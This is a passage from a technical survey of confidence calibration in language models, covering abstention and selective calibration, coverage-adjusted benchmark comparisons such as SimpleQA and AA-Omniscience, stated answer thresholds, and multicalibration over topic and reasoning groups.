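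Grading a random sample avoids this problem but can require many graded answers. Estimating an accuracy of about 80% to within 5 points takes roughly 250. Doing this for each of ten confidence bins would take about 2,500, and an evaluator who wanted the same precision for each language or subject would need about 2,500 for each one.

Setting a single threshold takes fewer labels. With 50 labeled pairs from Chatbot Arena, Badshah and colleagues could keep 25.9% of Qwen2.5-7B's verdicts while holding errors below 10%. They could keep 37.5% with 200 pairs and 43.4% with 1,000. Careless labeling can greatly reduce the share kept. When Badshah and colleagues flipped 10% of the labels at random, the share of Qwen2.5-32B's verdicts they could keep on RewardBench fell from 98.2% to 15.4%. With that many false labels, even a flawless judge would appear wrong 10% of the time.

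In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) calibrate a model's confidence without grading its answers. They ask the model each question twice and record whether the two answers agree. They then fit a curve that converts a score for the first answer, such as its average token probability, into the rate at which a second answer agrees with it. After that, they need only one answer per question to estimate confidence.

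The result is calibrated to agreement, which may differ from correctness. Let *C* be the reported confidence, *S* the chance that a second answer agrees with the first, and *Z* equal 1 if the first answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Then

$$\big|\mathbb{E}[Z\mid C]-C\big|\;\le\;\big|\mathbb{E}[S\mid C]-C\big|+\big|\mathbb{E}[Z-S\mid C]\big| .$$

On average, adding questions shrinks the first term on the right. The second term is the difference between correctness and agreement, and we can't measure that difference with ungraded questions. If a model keeps giving the same wrong answer, the method will assign that answer high confidence.

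One version of the method uses token probabilities as the score, and the other learns a score from the model's internal state. Zollo and colleagues tested the method with nine reasoning models on two mathematics sets and with six of those models on three question-answering sets. They also fitted the curve on one set and applied it to another of the same kind, where their guarantee no longer holds.

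| ECE | Mathematics, curve from same set | Mathematics, curve from other set | Question answering, curve from same set | Question answering, curve from other set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities, no curve | 0.102 | 0.101 | 0.293 | 0.290 |
| Token probabilities with curve | 0.045 | 0.140 | 0.094 | 0.180 |
| Learned score with curve | 0.046 | 0.095 | 0.119 | 0.157 |

(Nothing is fitted in the first row, so its small differences come from the averaging.)

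With token probabilities, a correction curve fitted on one mathematics set made calibration on the other worse than no correction. The learned score did better, though its error on mathematics still doubled. The learned version, fitted on some languages of a multilingual mathematics set and tested on others, had an ECE of 0.076, compared with 0.135 for uncorrected token probabilities. This fits the finding that translating questions matters less than changing their topic.

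A developer with many questions from users could avoid the transfer problem by fitting the curve directly on those questions, since the method works without grades. But it requires a way to tell whether two answers agree, which is simple when the answers are numbers and much harder when they are letters to customers.

Chatbot Arena provides some evidence from real users, who ask their own questions and vote for the better of two responses. Using their own measure of confidence, Badshah and colleagues found that all four of their models were worse calibrated on Chatbot Arena than on RewardBench, with an ECE of 0.112 to 0.169 compared with 0.062 to 0.104. These figures describe how well a model predicts which response a visitor will prefer, not how well it judges whether a response is true. People also visit the site partly to test models, so their questions may not be typical of everyday use.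 The researchers also left out ties, where a model's confidence may be least reliable.

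## Calibration when a model may decline to answer

If a model may reply "I don't know", its calibration figure covers only the questions it attempts, the *answered subset*. That subset changes when the model declines more or less often, even if the benchmark stays the same.

Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022), in *Calibrated Selective Classification*, describe such a system with a *selector*, a function *g* that looks at a question and outputs 1 (answer) or 0 (decline). The *coverage* is the share of questions that the system answers, Pr[*g(x)* = 1]. The system is *selectively calibrated* if, for every confidence value *p* that it uses when it answers,

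$$\Pr_{x\sim D}\big[\text{answer to } x \text{ is correct}\;\big|\;c(x)=p,\;g(x)=1\big]=p.$$

This is the ordinary definition of calibration, applied to the answered part of *D*. A system could meet this definition by answering only one easy question in a hundred, so Fisch and colleagues also set a minimum coverage, such as 80%.

### Declining at low confidence

A model that declines to answer below a confidence threshold is as well calibrated at each remaining confidence level as before, but its overall expected calibration error (ECE) can rise. Suppose a model gives 500 answers with 90% confidence, of which 400 are right, and 500 with 50% confidence, of which 250 are right. Its ECE is 0.05. If it declines to answer when its confidence is below 60%, its accuracy rises from 65% to 80%, but its ECE doubles to 0.10 because only the miscalibrated answers are left.

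Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, work out when a confidence threshold is the best way to avoid wrong answers. The best rule for choosing which questions to answer ranks them by a likelihood ratio, which is how common such a question is among those the model gets right divided by how common it is among those it gets wrong. Ranking questions by the chance of a right answer gives the same order, so a confidence threshold is optimal if confidence equals that chance on every question. Heng and Soh call a classifier with this property calibrated. Calibration over a distribution isn't enough, because a threshold keeps either all or none of the answers from the model that always gives 70% confidence.

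### Declining for other reasons

A model may also decline because of a question's topic or language, or because of a habit it acquired in training, and this can improve calibration. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with 80% confidence in each answer. It is right on 560 of 700 questions in English (80%) and 180 of 300 in Portuguese (60%), so its overall accuracy is 74% and it is overconfident by 6 points. If it declines every question in Portuguese, its accuracy on the questions it answers rises to 80%, which matches its confidence, but people who ask in Portuguese no longer get answers.

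A rule that makes a model refuse certain questions can also spoil its calibration. Take a calibrated model that gives 1,000 answers with 80% confidence and is right on 800. Suppose 200 of the questions are about medicines, and it gets 190 of those right. If safety training makes it refuse questions about medicines, 610 of the remaining 800 answers are right, or about 76%, and the model is now overconfident by about 4 points.

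Refusals can also track correctness better than stated confidence does. If the same model declined 60% of the 200 questions it would get wrong and 10% of the 800 it would get right, it would answer 720 questions correctly and 80 incorrectly. Its accuracy would be 90%, but its stated confidence would still be 80%. These refusals would help users, but they would leave the model underconfident by 10 points on the questions it answered.

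### Declining when the confidence is unreliable

Most selectors are designed to avoid wrong answers, but Fisch and colleagues want one that avoids misleading confidence. In their example, a model estimates that a patient has a 30% chance of developing lung cancer. A prediction of "no cancer" would probably be right, but the doctor needs to know about the 30%. A selector that keeps only clear cases would leave this patient out. Fisch and colleagues want to keep the model's estimate as long as the 30% is reliable.

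There is a proof that for any model, distribution and minimum coverage (the share of questions the model must answer), some selector, or rule for choosing which questions to answer, gives a calibration error no larger than the error without declining. If the model uses many confidence levels, the selector can decline questions at the levels with the largest errors, which can't raise the average error on the rest. But a developer can't learn from the proof which levels those are, and declining may not reduce the error at all. A model that says 80% on every question and has a 60% chance of being right on each stays overconfident by 20 points whichever questions the selector keeps.

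To find a useful selector, Fisch and colleagues train a small neural network and leave the original model unchanged. The network receives the model's confidence and several measures of how unusual the input is. In training, every pair of examples *i* and *j* adds a penalty

$$g_i\,g_j\,(y_i-c_i)^2\,(y_j-c_j)^2\,k(c_i,c_j),$$

where *g* is the network's score for keeping an example, *c* the model's confidence, *y* the outcome (1 or 0), and *k* a factor that is larger when the two confidences are close. A second term stops the network from declining everything. The researchers then use examples without labels to set a cutoff that gives the coverage they want.

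They also alter the training data repeatedly so that the selector learns to handle unfamiliar inputs. They rotate photographs or change their contrast, and they vary how many lung scans come from each of 33 hospitals. They then test the selector on photographs with other kinds of changes, such as blur and noise, and on 1,337 scans from another hospital.

The trained selector's calibration error, averaged over coverage levels, was 18–25% lower than that of common selectors such as a confidence threshold. On the lung scans, the confidence threshold mostly kept patients whose predicted risk was near zero, and it declined a disproportionate share of those who later developed cancer. The trained selector kept a more typical mix of patients. Declining the most unusual inputs sometimes left calibration worse than answering everything.

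The penalty measures uncertainty as well as miscalibration. An answer with 50% confidence is 0.5 away from the outcome whether it is right or wrong, so even perfectly calibrated answers at 50% get larger penalties on average than those at 90%. This should push the selector toward near-certain answers, although the mix of patients it kept suggests the effect was small on the lung scans.

Fisch and colleagues didn't test language models, and their method would need several changes to work on them. A developer could vary the mix of topics or languages, as Fisch and colleagues varied the mix of hospitals, but rotating a picture has no obvious equivalent for a question. Measuring how unusual a question is would require comparing it with the model's training text, which is enormous and which outsiders usually can't access. A language model also produces its own refusals, so a separate selector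 would only receive the answers that remained after those refusals.

### Mixed questions and unequal groups

Selectors based on a single confidence threshold had shown two weaknesses before Fisch and colleagues' work. In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) trained a model on SQuAD, a dataset of questions whose answers appear in Wikipedia passages. Half of their test questions came from SQuAD and half from one of five other sets, including news and trivia questions. At 60% confidence, the model was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and 45% of the time on the other questions. If equal numbers of these answers had come from each half, overall accuracy would have been about 62%, and the model would have looked nearly calibrated at 60% confidence.

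A threshold on this confidence is a poor way to choose which questions to answer, because answers given with about 60% confidence are right 80% of the time on SQuAD but only 45% of the time on other questions. With a threshold, the system could answer only 48% of the questions while keeping accuracy at 80%. Kamath and colleagues trained a second program to predict the model's errors from the length of the passage, the length of the answer and the model's five highest probabilities. This raised the share it could answer at the same accuracy to 56%, although the second program had never seen questions from the unfamiliar set in the test. A perfect selector would have reached 75%. When all the test questions came from SQuAD, or all from the other sets, the second program had almost no advantage, so the threshold failed mainly because the questions were mixed.

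The other weakness is that declining can help some groups much more than others. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested classifiers on five image and text datasets. One task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, with groups based on the correct answer and on whether negation words were present. When a threshold cut coverage from 100% to 50%, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the weakest group and from 77% to 95% in the next weakest, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20. When the task was to identify hair color in photographs, accuracy in the weakest group fell as the classifier declined more often, because its more confident answers for that group were more often wrong.

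Jones and colleagues compared these results with an imaginary selector that kept the same numbers of right and wrong answers but chose them at random, regardless of group. The weakest groups did worse under the real thresholds than under random selection. Declining to answer improved accuracy in every group when the classifiers were trained to be similarly accurate across groups. The cause they identified, a cue that usually works but fails in one group, could also affect a language model, though the classifiers they tested were not chatbots.

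### Why "correct given attempted" is not a fair comparison

Benchmarks that allow refusals often report accuracy on only the questions a model attempts, which Wei and colleagues call "correct given attempted". Their SimpleQA results show how much this figure depends on the share of questions the model attempts.

| Model on SimpleQA | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted | Correct given attempted |
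|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | 1.0% | 38.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 36.1% | 35.0% | 44.5% |
| o1-mini | 8.1% | 63.4% | 28.5% | 11.3% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1% | 19.6% | 75.3% | 20.6% |

(Wei and colleagues print 38.0% for GPT-4o in the last column, but their other columns give 38.6%.)

GPT-4o's 38.6% accuracy covers almost the whole benchmark, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 44.5% covers only the 65% of questions that Claude chose to answer. If Claude had guessed on the rest and got 27% of them right, it would have matched GPT-4o's accuracy on the full benchmark. GPT-4o would have beaten Claude while answering the same share of questions if it had declined another 34% of them and its accuracy on those was below 27%. The published figures are therefore not enough to determine which model knows more about the questions it is willing to answer.

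A fairer comparison varies each model's confidence threshold and compares accuracy at equal coverage. Coverage also affects comparisons of calibration, since an ECE computed on 65% of the questions and one computed on 99% describe different sets of questions. Wei and colleagues avoided much of this problem by asking for a "best guess" when they measured calibration. This wording discourages refusals, so for models that often decline, the calibration results probably cover more questions than the accuracy figures.

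The F-score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on all questions and accuracy on attempted questions. With *C* right answers, *A* attempts and *N* questions, it equals 2*C*/(*N* + *A*). One more attempt raises the expected F-score if its chance of being right is more than half the current F-score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's F-score was 35.0%, so it would have raised its expected score by answering any declined question on which it had more than a 17.5% chance of being right.

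Newer models still differ widely in how often they answer. In AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of about 6,000 factual questions, Artificial Analysis (2025) adds a point for each right answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and gives nothing for declining. If a model gets *a*% of all questions right and scores *I* on the resulting index, it got (*a* − *I*)% wrong and answered (2*a* − *I*)%.

In spring 2026, Artificial Analysis listed Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with 55% accuracy and an index of 33, and GPT-5.5 with 57% accuracy and an index of 20. By autumn, it listed Claude Fable 5.1 with 68% accuracy and an index of 46. The last two columns are calculated from these rounded figures.

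| Model on AA-Omniscience | Correct, of all questions | Index | Coverage | Correct given attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 20 | 94% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 55% | 33 | 77% | 71% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 46 | 90% | 76% |

Out of every 100 questions, GPT-5.5 attempted 17 more than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, getting 2 more right and 15 more wrong. In the autumn, Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest index, 54, but was not among the top three in accuracy, where third place was 66%. It therefore answered at most about 78% of the questions and got at least about 85% of those right.

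Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers and refusals. The rate is easy to misread because it leaves out right answers. A model with 95 right answers, 4 wrong ones and 1 refusal has a rate of 80%. A model with 10 right answers, 10 wrong ones and 80 refusals has a rate of 11%, although half of the answers it gave are wrong.

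### Stating the threshold

Whether a model should answer a question on which it is 60% confident depends on the cost of a mistake. Most benchmarks give a mistake no extra cost. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* examined ten popular ones and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", so a guess could only help. It proposes that each question's instructions state a threshold *t*. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the chance of being right is *p*, the expected score for answering is

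$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%. (The paper prints 2 points for 75%, but its formula gives 3.)

Suppose a calibrated model is 95%, 80%, 60% and 30% confident, respectively, in its answers to four equal-sized groups of questions. Its best choices under each threshold would be as follows.

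| Stated threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Coverage | Accuracy on answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100% | 66% |
| 50% | 1 | 75% | 78% |
| 75% | 3 | 50% | 88% |
| 90% | 9 | 25% | 95% |

Only the set of answered questions changes from row to row. The model's knowledge and confidence stay the same, and it is calibrated on each answered subset. A score also depends on which questions the model answers, so it is hard to interpret when the model isn't told the threshold. AA-Omniscience's penalty of 1 point corresponds to a threshold of 50%. The model in the table would have an index of 42.5 if it answered above 50% confidence, but only 22.5 if a cautious developer had trained it to answer above 90%.

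A stated threshold also penalizes overconfidence. A model that gives its answers 95% confidence but is right 80% of the time would answer under the 90% threshold and lose an average of 1 point per answer.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* calls a model *behaviorally calibrated* if, at every threshold, it answers when its chance of being right is above the threshold and declines when it is below. An evaluator can test this without asking the model to state its confidence. For example, if the model answers some questions at a threshold of 75% but declines them at 90%, its accuracy on those questions should be between 75% and 90%. It isn't enough to check that accuracy exceeds 90% at the 90% threshold, because many near-certain answers could keep the average above 90% despite a few poor guesses.

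Models don't always follow such instructions. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for one of their birthdays and told it to reply only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Developers can instead reward declining during training. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one 0 and a refusal *r*, the model does best by answering only when its chance of being right is above *r*. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for "I don't know" could greatly reduce wrong answers without severely hurting performance, particularly in larger models.

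*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses short factual questions to compare training a model to decline with selecting its answers by calibrated confidence. It warns that the answer key may omit valid answers. If training counts such answers as wrong, the model may learn to decline questions it can answer.

### What to report

An evaluator who lets a model decline should report the model's coverage, the share of questions it answered, alongside its calibration on those questions. Reporting coverage for each important group of questions would also show whether the model declined mostly questions in one language, for example. The evaluator should also report any stated threshold or penalty, since a different threshold would have produced a different set of answered questions.

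The evaluator should also try to measure the model's confidence on the declined questions by asking for a best guess and a confidence level in a separate run. If the model gives those guesses 20% confidence and about 20% are right, its refusals are consistent with its confidence. If it gives them 85%, something other than low confidence is causing the refusals, and the calibration of its answers may change when the developer adjusts how readily it refuses. The guesses are imperfect evidence, because a model required to answer may not give the answer it would otherwise have withheld.

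When a model won't guess at questions it would otherwise decline, its coverage still limits how far its accuracy on the full set could differ from the published figure. On SimpleQA, GPT-4o would have scored between 38.2% and 39.2% if it had answered every question, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet between 28.9% and 63.9%.

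## Calibration on many groups of questions at once

A developer can correct a model's confidence without retraining the model. The simplest method, *histogram binning*, groups graded answers by the model's confidence and replaces the confidence in each group with the group's accuracy. If a model is right on 70% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence, the system reports 70% for later answers of that kind. The corrected confidence is calibrated over the whole question distribution, but it can still be too high on one subject and too low on another.

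### Separate groups

*Group calibration* requires confidence to match accuracy within each of several named groups. For every group *g* and every confidence value *p* that the system uses there,

$$\Pr_{x\sim D}\big[\text{answer to } x \text{ is correct}\;\big|\;c(x)=p,\;x\in g\big]=p.$$

If every question belongs to exactly one group, a developer can run histogram binning separately in each group. *QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores* (Manggala, Mastakouri and colleagues, 2024) does this for groups of question-and-answer pairs. In the paper's example, a model gives 80% confidence to four answers, whose chances of being right are 60%, 70%, 90% and 100%. These average 80%, so the model is calibrated on the four together. If the first two answers form one group and the last two another, the correction changes the confidence to 65% in the first group and 95% in the second, which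 is within 5 points of each answer's real chance.

A program forms the groups automatically. A small language model, DistilBERT, first converts the text of each question and answer into a list of 768 numbers, with similar numbers for similar texts. The program splits the question-answer pairs in two by one of these numbers, splits each part by another, and so on. Within each final group, it sorts the answers by confidence into bins of, say, 50. With ten such bins, each group needs 500 graded answers. Each round of splitting doubles the number of groups, so four rounds would require 8,000 answers in total. For groups with too few answers, a second version of the method first adjusts the confidences with a curve that can use data from several groups.

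Manggala and colleagues report that their corrections improved calibration within the groups by around 10–40% on five question-answering benchmarks. But the program's groups may not match any that a user would name, so a lawyer who reads that a system is calibrated on each of 16 clusters of text still doesn't know whether it is calibrated on legal questions.

### Overlapping groups

A question in Portuguese about the dose of a medicine is both a medical question and a question in Portuguese. If a developer corrects the model's confidence separately for each group, the answer gets two different confidences. *Multicalibration* requires a single confidence for each answer that is calibrated on every group in a family, even when the groups overlap.

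*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced multicalibration to prevent discrimination by programs that make predictions about people. A lender could predict that everyone in a disadvantaged community has the community's average chance of repaying a loan. These predictions would be calibrated on the community, but the lender would refuse its qualified members. Multicalibration prevents this if the family includes a group made up of the qualified members, identified, for example, by their income and payment history.

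The family can only include groups that someone can identify before knowing the outcome. Otherwise, it could include the group of questions the model got wrong, and it is unfair to judge a model only on those.

The algorithm that Hébert-Johnson and colleagues propose for reaching multicalibration uses graded answers. It compares the accuracy of a group's answers at one confidence level with their confidence, and if the gap exceeds a tolerance, it shifts the confidence of all those answers by the gap. It repeats this for every group and level until no gap exceeds the tolerance, skipping combinations with very few answers. The original version starts with every prediction at 50%, while researchers who apply it to language models start from the model's own confidence.

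Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers with 80% confidence and is right on 800. We check its calibration on three groups: all questions, medical questions, and questions in Portuguese, with a tolerance of 5 percentage points.

| Questions | Answers | Accuracy | Confidence at start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, Portuguese | 40 | 40% | 80% | 60% | 40% |
| Other, Portuguese | 160 | 65% | 80% | 60% | 60% |
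| Medical, English | 160 | 85% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Other, English | 640 | 85% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

At the start, accuracy is 80% overall, 76% on medical questions and 60% on questions in Portuguese. Only the Portuguese gap exceeds 5 points, so round 1 lowers the confidence of all 200 Portuguese answers to 60%.

Now 40 medical answers have 60% confidence, but only 16 (40%) are right, a gap of 20 points. The medical group passed the first check because its English answers hid this error. Round 2 lowers the confidence of those 40 answers to 40%. No remaining gap exceeds 5 points, so the algorithm stops.

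Correcting by subject alone would have given a medical question in Portuguese 76% confidence, and correcting by language alone would have given it 60%, but the accuracy on these questions was 40%. John Smith raises the same problem, because the statistics for Englishmen and for consumptives both apply to him. Multicalibration doesn't always solve it. Here the algorithm found the 40 answers only because round 1 had moved the Portuguese answers to their own confidence level. A developer who cares about medical questions in Portuguese should add them to the family as a group.

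The result also depends on the tolerance. The correction raised the model's ECE over all 1,000 answers from zero to 0.048, because it left 960 answers underconfident by 5 points. With a tolerance of 4 points, two more rounds could remove these errors.

### Why the algorithm stops, and how much data it needs

Each shift lowers the Brier score. Suppose the answers to be shifted are a fraction *μ* of the total, and their accuracy minus their confidence is *δ*. Adding *δ* to each confidence *c* changes the score by

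$$\mu\,\mathbb{E}\big[(c+\delta-y)^2-(c-y)^2\big]=\mu\big(2\delta\cdot(-\delta)+\delta^2\big)=-\mu\delta^2,$$

where *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the average of *c* − *y* is −*δ*. In the example, round 1 lowers the score by 0.2 × 0.2² = 0.008 and round 2 by 0.04 × 0.2² = 0.0016, from 0.16 to 0.1504.

The Brier score can't fall below zero, so the shifts must end. If the algorithm corrects only gaps above 5 points in sets that hold at least 1% of the answers, each shift lowers the score by more than 0.000025. If the score starts at 0.16, the algorithm can make at most 6,400 shifts. For the same reason, multicalibration increases squared error very little, if at all, as Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove.

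The argument so far concerns the graded answers. To make the result hold for new cases from the same source, the number of graded cases that suffices grows in proportion to

$$\frac{\log(\text{number of groups})}{\alpha^{5.5}\,\gamma^{1.5}},$$

where *α* is the tolerance and *γ* is the smallest group's share of all cases. Going from 100 groups to 10,000 only doubles this figure. Halving the smallest group's share multiplies it by 2.8, and halving the tolerance multiplies it by 45. The number of groups matters so little because the chance of a badly wrong estimate in any one group shrinks exponentially as data accumulate. A modest amount of extra data therefore keeps all the estimates accurate at once. Computing time grows faster, in proportion to the number of groups, because the algorithm has to check each one.

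Small groups are the more serious problem in practice. Round 2 above relied on 40 answers, so its standard error is about 8 points, which is more than the tolerance. An evaluator who wants 500 graded answers from a group that makes up 1% of the questions would have to grade answers to about 50,000 randomly chosen questions, or search for questions from that group.

Repeated corrections can also fit the predictions to chance patterns in data the algorithm has already used, because each correction determines which sets of answers it examines next. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues limit this risk with a technique from data privacy. The algorithm submits its current estimate and receives a new value, with noise added, only if the estimate is far off.

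### Grouping loss

A developer may not know which groups to list. Measuring the *grouping loss* can at least show that errors remain hidden inside the confidence bins. Let *s* be the chance that the answer to a question is right, *c* its confidence, and *a* the accuracy of all answers with that confidence. The Brier score then splits into three parts:

$$\text{Brier}=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(c-a)^2]}_{\text{calibration loss}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(a-s)^2]}_{\text{grouping loss}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[s(1-s)]}_{\text{irreducible loss}} .$$

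If all the answers within each row of the table have the same chance of being right, the 1,000 answers above have a calibration loss of 0, a grouping loss of 0.012 and an irreducible loss of 0.148 before the corrections. After round 2, the grouping loss is 0 and the calibration loss is 0.0024. An ordinary reliability diagram would show only the calibration loss, so it would make the original confidence look better than the corrected confidence.

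In *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024) asked Mistral-7B for the birth dates of 5,000 people and measured its confidence by how consistent its repeated answers were. Confidence was close to accuracy over the full set of questions. Calibration was satisfactory for questions about American and French people, but very poor for questions about almost all Indian and Chinese people.

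Nobody can observe *s* for a single question, so researchers estimate the grouping loss from differences between groups of questions. They use a decision tree to split the questions by the model's internal representation of each one. Then, on a separate set of questions, they compare the accuracy of different branches at the same confidence. This gives a lower bound on the grouping loss, because questions within a branch may also differ in *s*.

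On questions about birth dates, Mistral-7B's estimated grouping loss was only about 2% of its Brier score, despite the poor results for Indian and Chinese people. The estimate is a lower bound, and it is averaged over all questions, so large errors in a small group can add little to it. A low estimate is therefore weak evidence that every group is well calibrated. Chen and colleagues also calibrated each subgroup separately, and report that this improved both the grouping loss and the Brier score.

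### Groups made from prompts

*Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) forms groups by clustering prompts with similar text and by *self-annotation*, in which the language model answers yes-or-no questions about each prompt, such as whether it is about mathematics or requires at least high-school knowledge. Self-annotated groups are easy for people to understand, but the extra questions take time and computing power, and the model may answer some of them wrongly.

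They tested four models on six datasets and took confidence from the probabilities the models gave to "True" and "False". The basic algorithm tended to overfit by correcting for chance patterns in the graded answers. Their improved version adjusts the confidence of larger sets of answers, such as all those in a group below some confidence level, instead of only those at a single level. It fits a curve to each set instead of adding a constant, and it stops when the squared error on separate validation data no longer falls or when the next set to be corrected is too small.

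| Mean Brier score of four models | MMLU | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.305 | 0.280 | 0.476 |
| Histogram binning, no groups | 0.230 | 0.203 | 0.204 |
| Basic multicalibration | 0.252 | 0.208 | 0.305 |
| Improved multicalibration | 0.225 | 0.197 | 0.202 |

On all six datasets, the basic algorithm did worse than histogram binning without groups. The improved version was usually slightly better than histogram binning, but most of the gain over the uncorrected confidence came from calibration that ignored groups.

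The benefit was clearer within subjects. Detommaso and colleagues used self-annotated groups to correct confidence on MMLU, then measured the squared calibration error in 16 subject areas. In law, the typical error fell from about 36 percentage points to 9, compared with 22 for histogram binning. In medicine, it fell from 25 points to 8, compared with 23 for histogram binning. The improved version had the lowest error of the methods tested in ten of the 16 areas, but it did worse than histogram binning in religion and slightly worse than no correction on miscellaneous questions.

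### Groups made from reasoning

To make the corrections by topic described earlier, Fedorova and colleagues applied the basic multicalibration algorithm to Qwen3-8B. They clustered the questions on each benchmark into 27 to 42 overlapping topic groups. The corrections left errors within topics, for example on the computer security questions where the model had seriously considered more than one answer.

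To cover those errors, they added groups based on the model's written reasoning. Another model, Gemma4-31B, read the reasoning and answered ten yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it expressed uncertainty, admitted a guess, corrected an earlier claim or independently checked a step. These features only need to be related to the first model's errors, so the reasoning doesn't have to be a faithful account of how that model reached its answer.

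The table adds a constant confidence equal to the model's accuracy on each benchmark, calculated from the published accuracies.

| Brier score | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant confidence | 0.139 | 0.186 | 0.236 | 0.166 |
| No correction | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| Histogram binning, no groups | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Topic groups | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
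| Reasoning groups | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| Both | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

On MMLU and MMLU-Pro, histogram binning barely beat assigning every answer the same confidence, so the original confidence contained little information about which answers were right. The groups provided some of that information, and adding reasoning groups to topic groups lowered the Brier score by 4.5% to 15.0%.

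Reasoning groups also improved calibration across topics, even when the algorithm had no information about topics. On PopQA, the squared error in the worst topic was 0.192 with reasoning groups alone, less than half the error with histogram binning but about twice the error with topic groups. Adding reasoning groups to topic groups didn't consistently reduce the worst topic's error.

A version that uses less compute forms groups from the length of the reasoning and the frequency of expressions such as "perhaps" and "however", so it needs no second model to analyze the reasoning. Adding these features to the topic groups lowered the Brier score on all four benchmarks, but by less than adding the yes-or-no questions did.

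Adding more groups doesn't always help. Fedorova and colleagues construct a case with three equally common questions. The model's chances of answering them correctly are 100%, 0% and 60%, and its confidences are 20%, 80% and 20%. If the only group contains the first two questions, the algorithm correctly moves their confidences to 100% and 0%. If a second group contains all three, the algorithm first raises the confidences on the first and third questions from 20% to 80%. All three are now at 80%, and the remaining errors are within the example's loose tolerance, so the algorithm stops and leaves 80% confidence on the second question, which the model always gets wrong.

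### Corrections applied to other benchmarks

Multicalibration covers only the groups in its family, and only for questions from the same distribution as the graded ones. Detommaso and colleagues warn that their guarantees don't hold for prompts written to defeat them. A large family of groups gives some protection when the mix of questions changes, but only if accuracy at each confidence level within the groups stays about the same.

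Fedorova and colleagues fitted corrections on each of their four benchmarks and applied them to the other three, making twelve transfers. Four of these transfers show the range of results.

| Fitted on | Tested on | No correction | Topic groups | Reasoning groups | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | MMLU | 0.233 | 0.142 | 0.118 | 0.119 |
| MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | 0.294 | 0.245 | 0.174 | 0.176 |
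| MMLU | PopQA | 0.382 | 0.468 | 0.245 | 0.259 |
| PopQA | MMLU | 0.233 | 0.432 | 0.240 | 0.269 |

In three of the twelve transfers, corrections fitted to topic groups produced a worse Brier score than no correction. Two of these were between MMLU, where Qwen3-8B was right 83% of the time, and PopQA, where it was right 21% of the time. A correction learned on one of these benchmarks therefore tends to push confidence much too high or too low on the other. The topic groups may also fit the new questions poorly, since the program has to assign every question to a group it found on the first benchmark.

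Corrections based on reasoning groups transferred between benchmarks better than corrections based on topic groups. Adding reasoning groups to topic groups improved the Brier score in all twelve transfers, and dropping the topic groups improved it further in eleven. An expression of uncertainty probably has a similar meaning in a trivia answer and a law answer, whereas a topic may be much harder on one benchmark than on another. But even with reasoning groups alone, corrections fitted on PopQA made confidence on MMLU slightly worse than no correction. With both kinds of groups, corrections fitted on a benchmark's own questions always had a lower Brier score on that benchmark than corrections fitted on any other.

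## Calibration for one user's questions

A virologist who uses a language model at work asks it mostly about virology. When the model answers with 80% confidence, she wants to know how often such answers to her questions are right. She can't learn this from a calibration figure for all of MMLU, and virology was the worst calibrated of the five subjects that Li and colleagues pooled. Even a figure for virology may not apply to her, because her questions may be harder than the benchmark's.

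### How many graded answers it takes

The direct approach is to grade the model's answers to her questions. Suppose the model is right on only 70% of the answers it gives her with 80% confidence. A useful test would rarely raise an alarm about a calibrated model and would usually catch this one. If we accept a false alarm in 5% of tests and want to catch the 70% model in 80% of them, the number of graded answers we need is

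$$n=\left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.8\times 0.2}+0.84\sqrt{0.7\times 0.3}}{0.8-0.7}\right)^2\approx 137.$$

With 137 answers given at 80% confidence, a calibrated model would score between 73.3% and 86.7% in 95 tests out of 100, and a model with a true accuracy of 70% would score below 73.3% in about 80. Distinguishing a true accuracy of 80% from one of 60% takes 36 answers, while distinguishing 80% from 75% takes about 530. All these figures are for a single confidence bin.

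One user supplies far less data. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) covers 372 users of a programming assistant over nine weeks, with about 97 turns each. They gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to only about 200 of some 36,000 responses, roughly one rating for every two users. At that rate, one person would need about 44 years to supply 137 ratings for a single bin, even if every rating fell into that bin.

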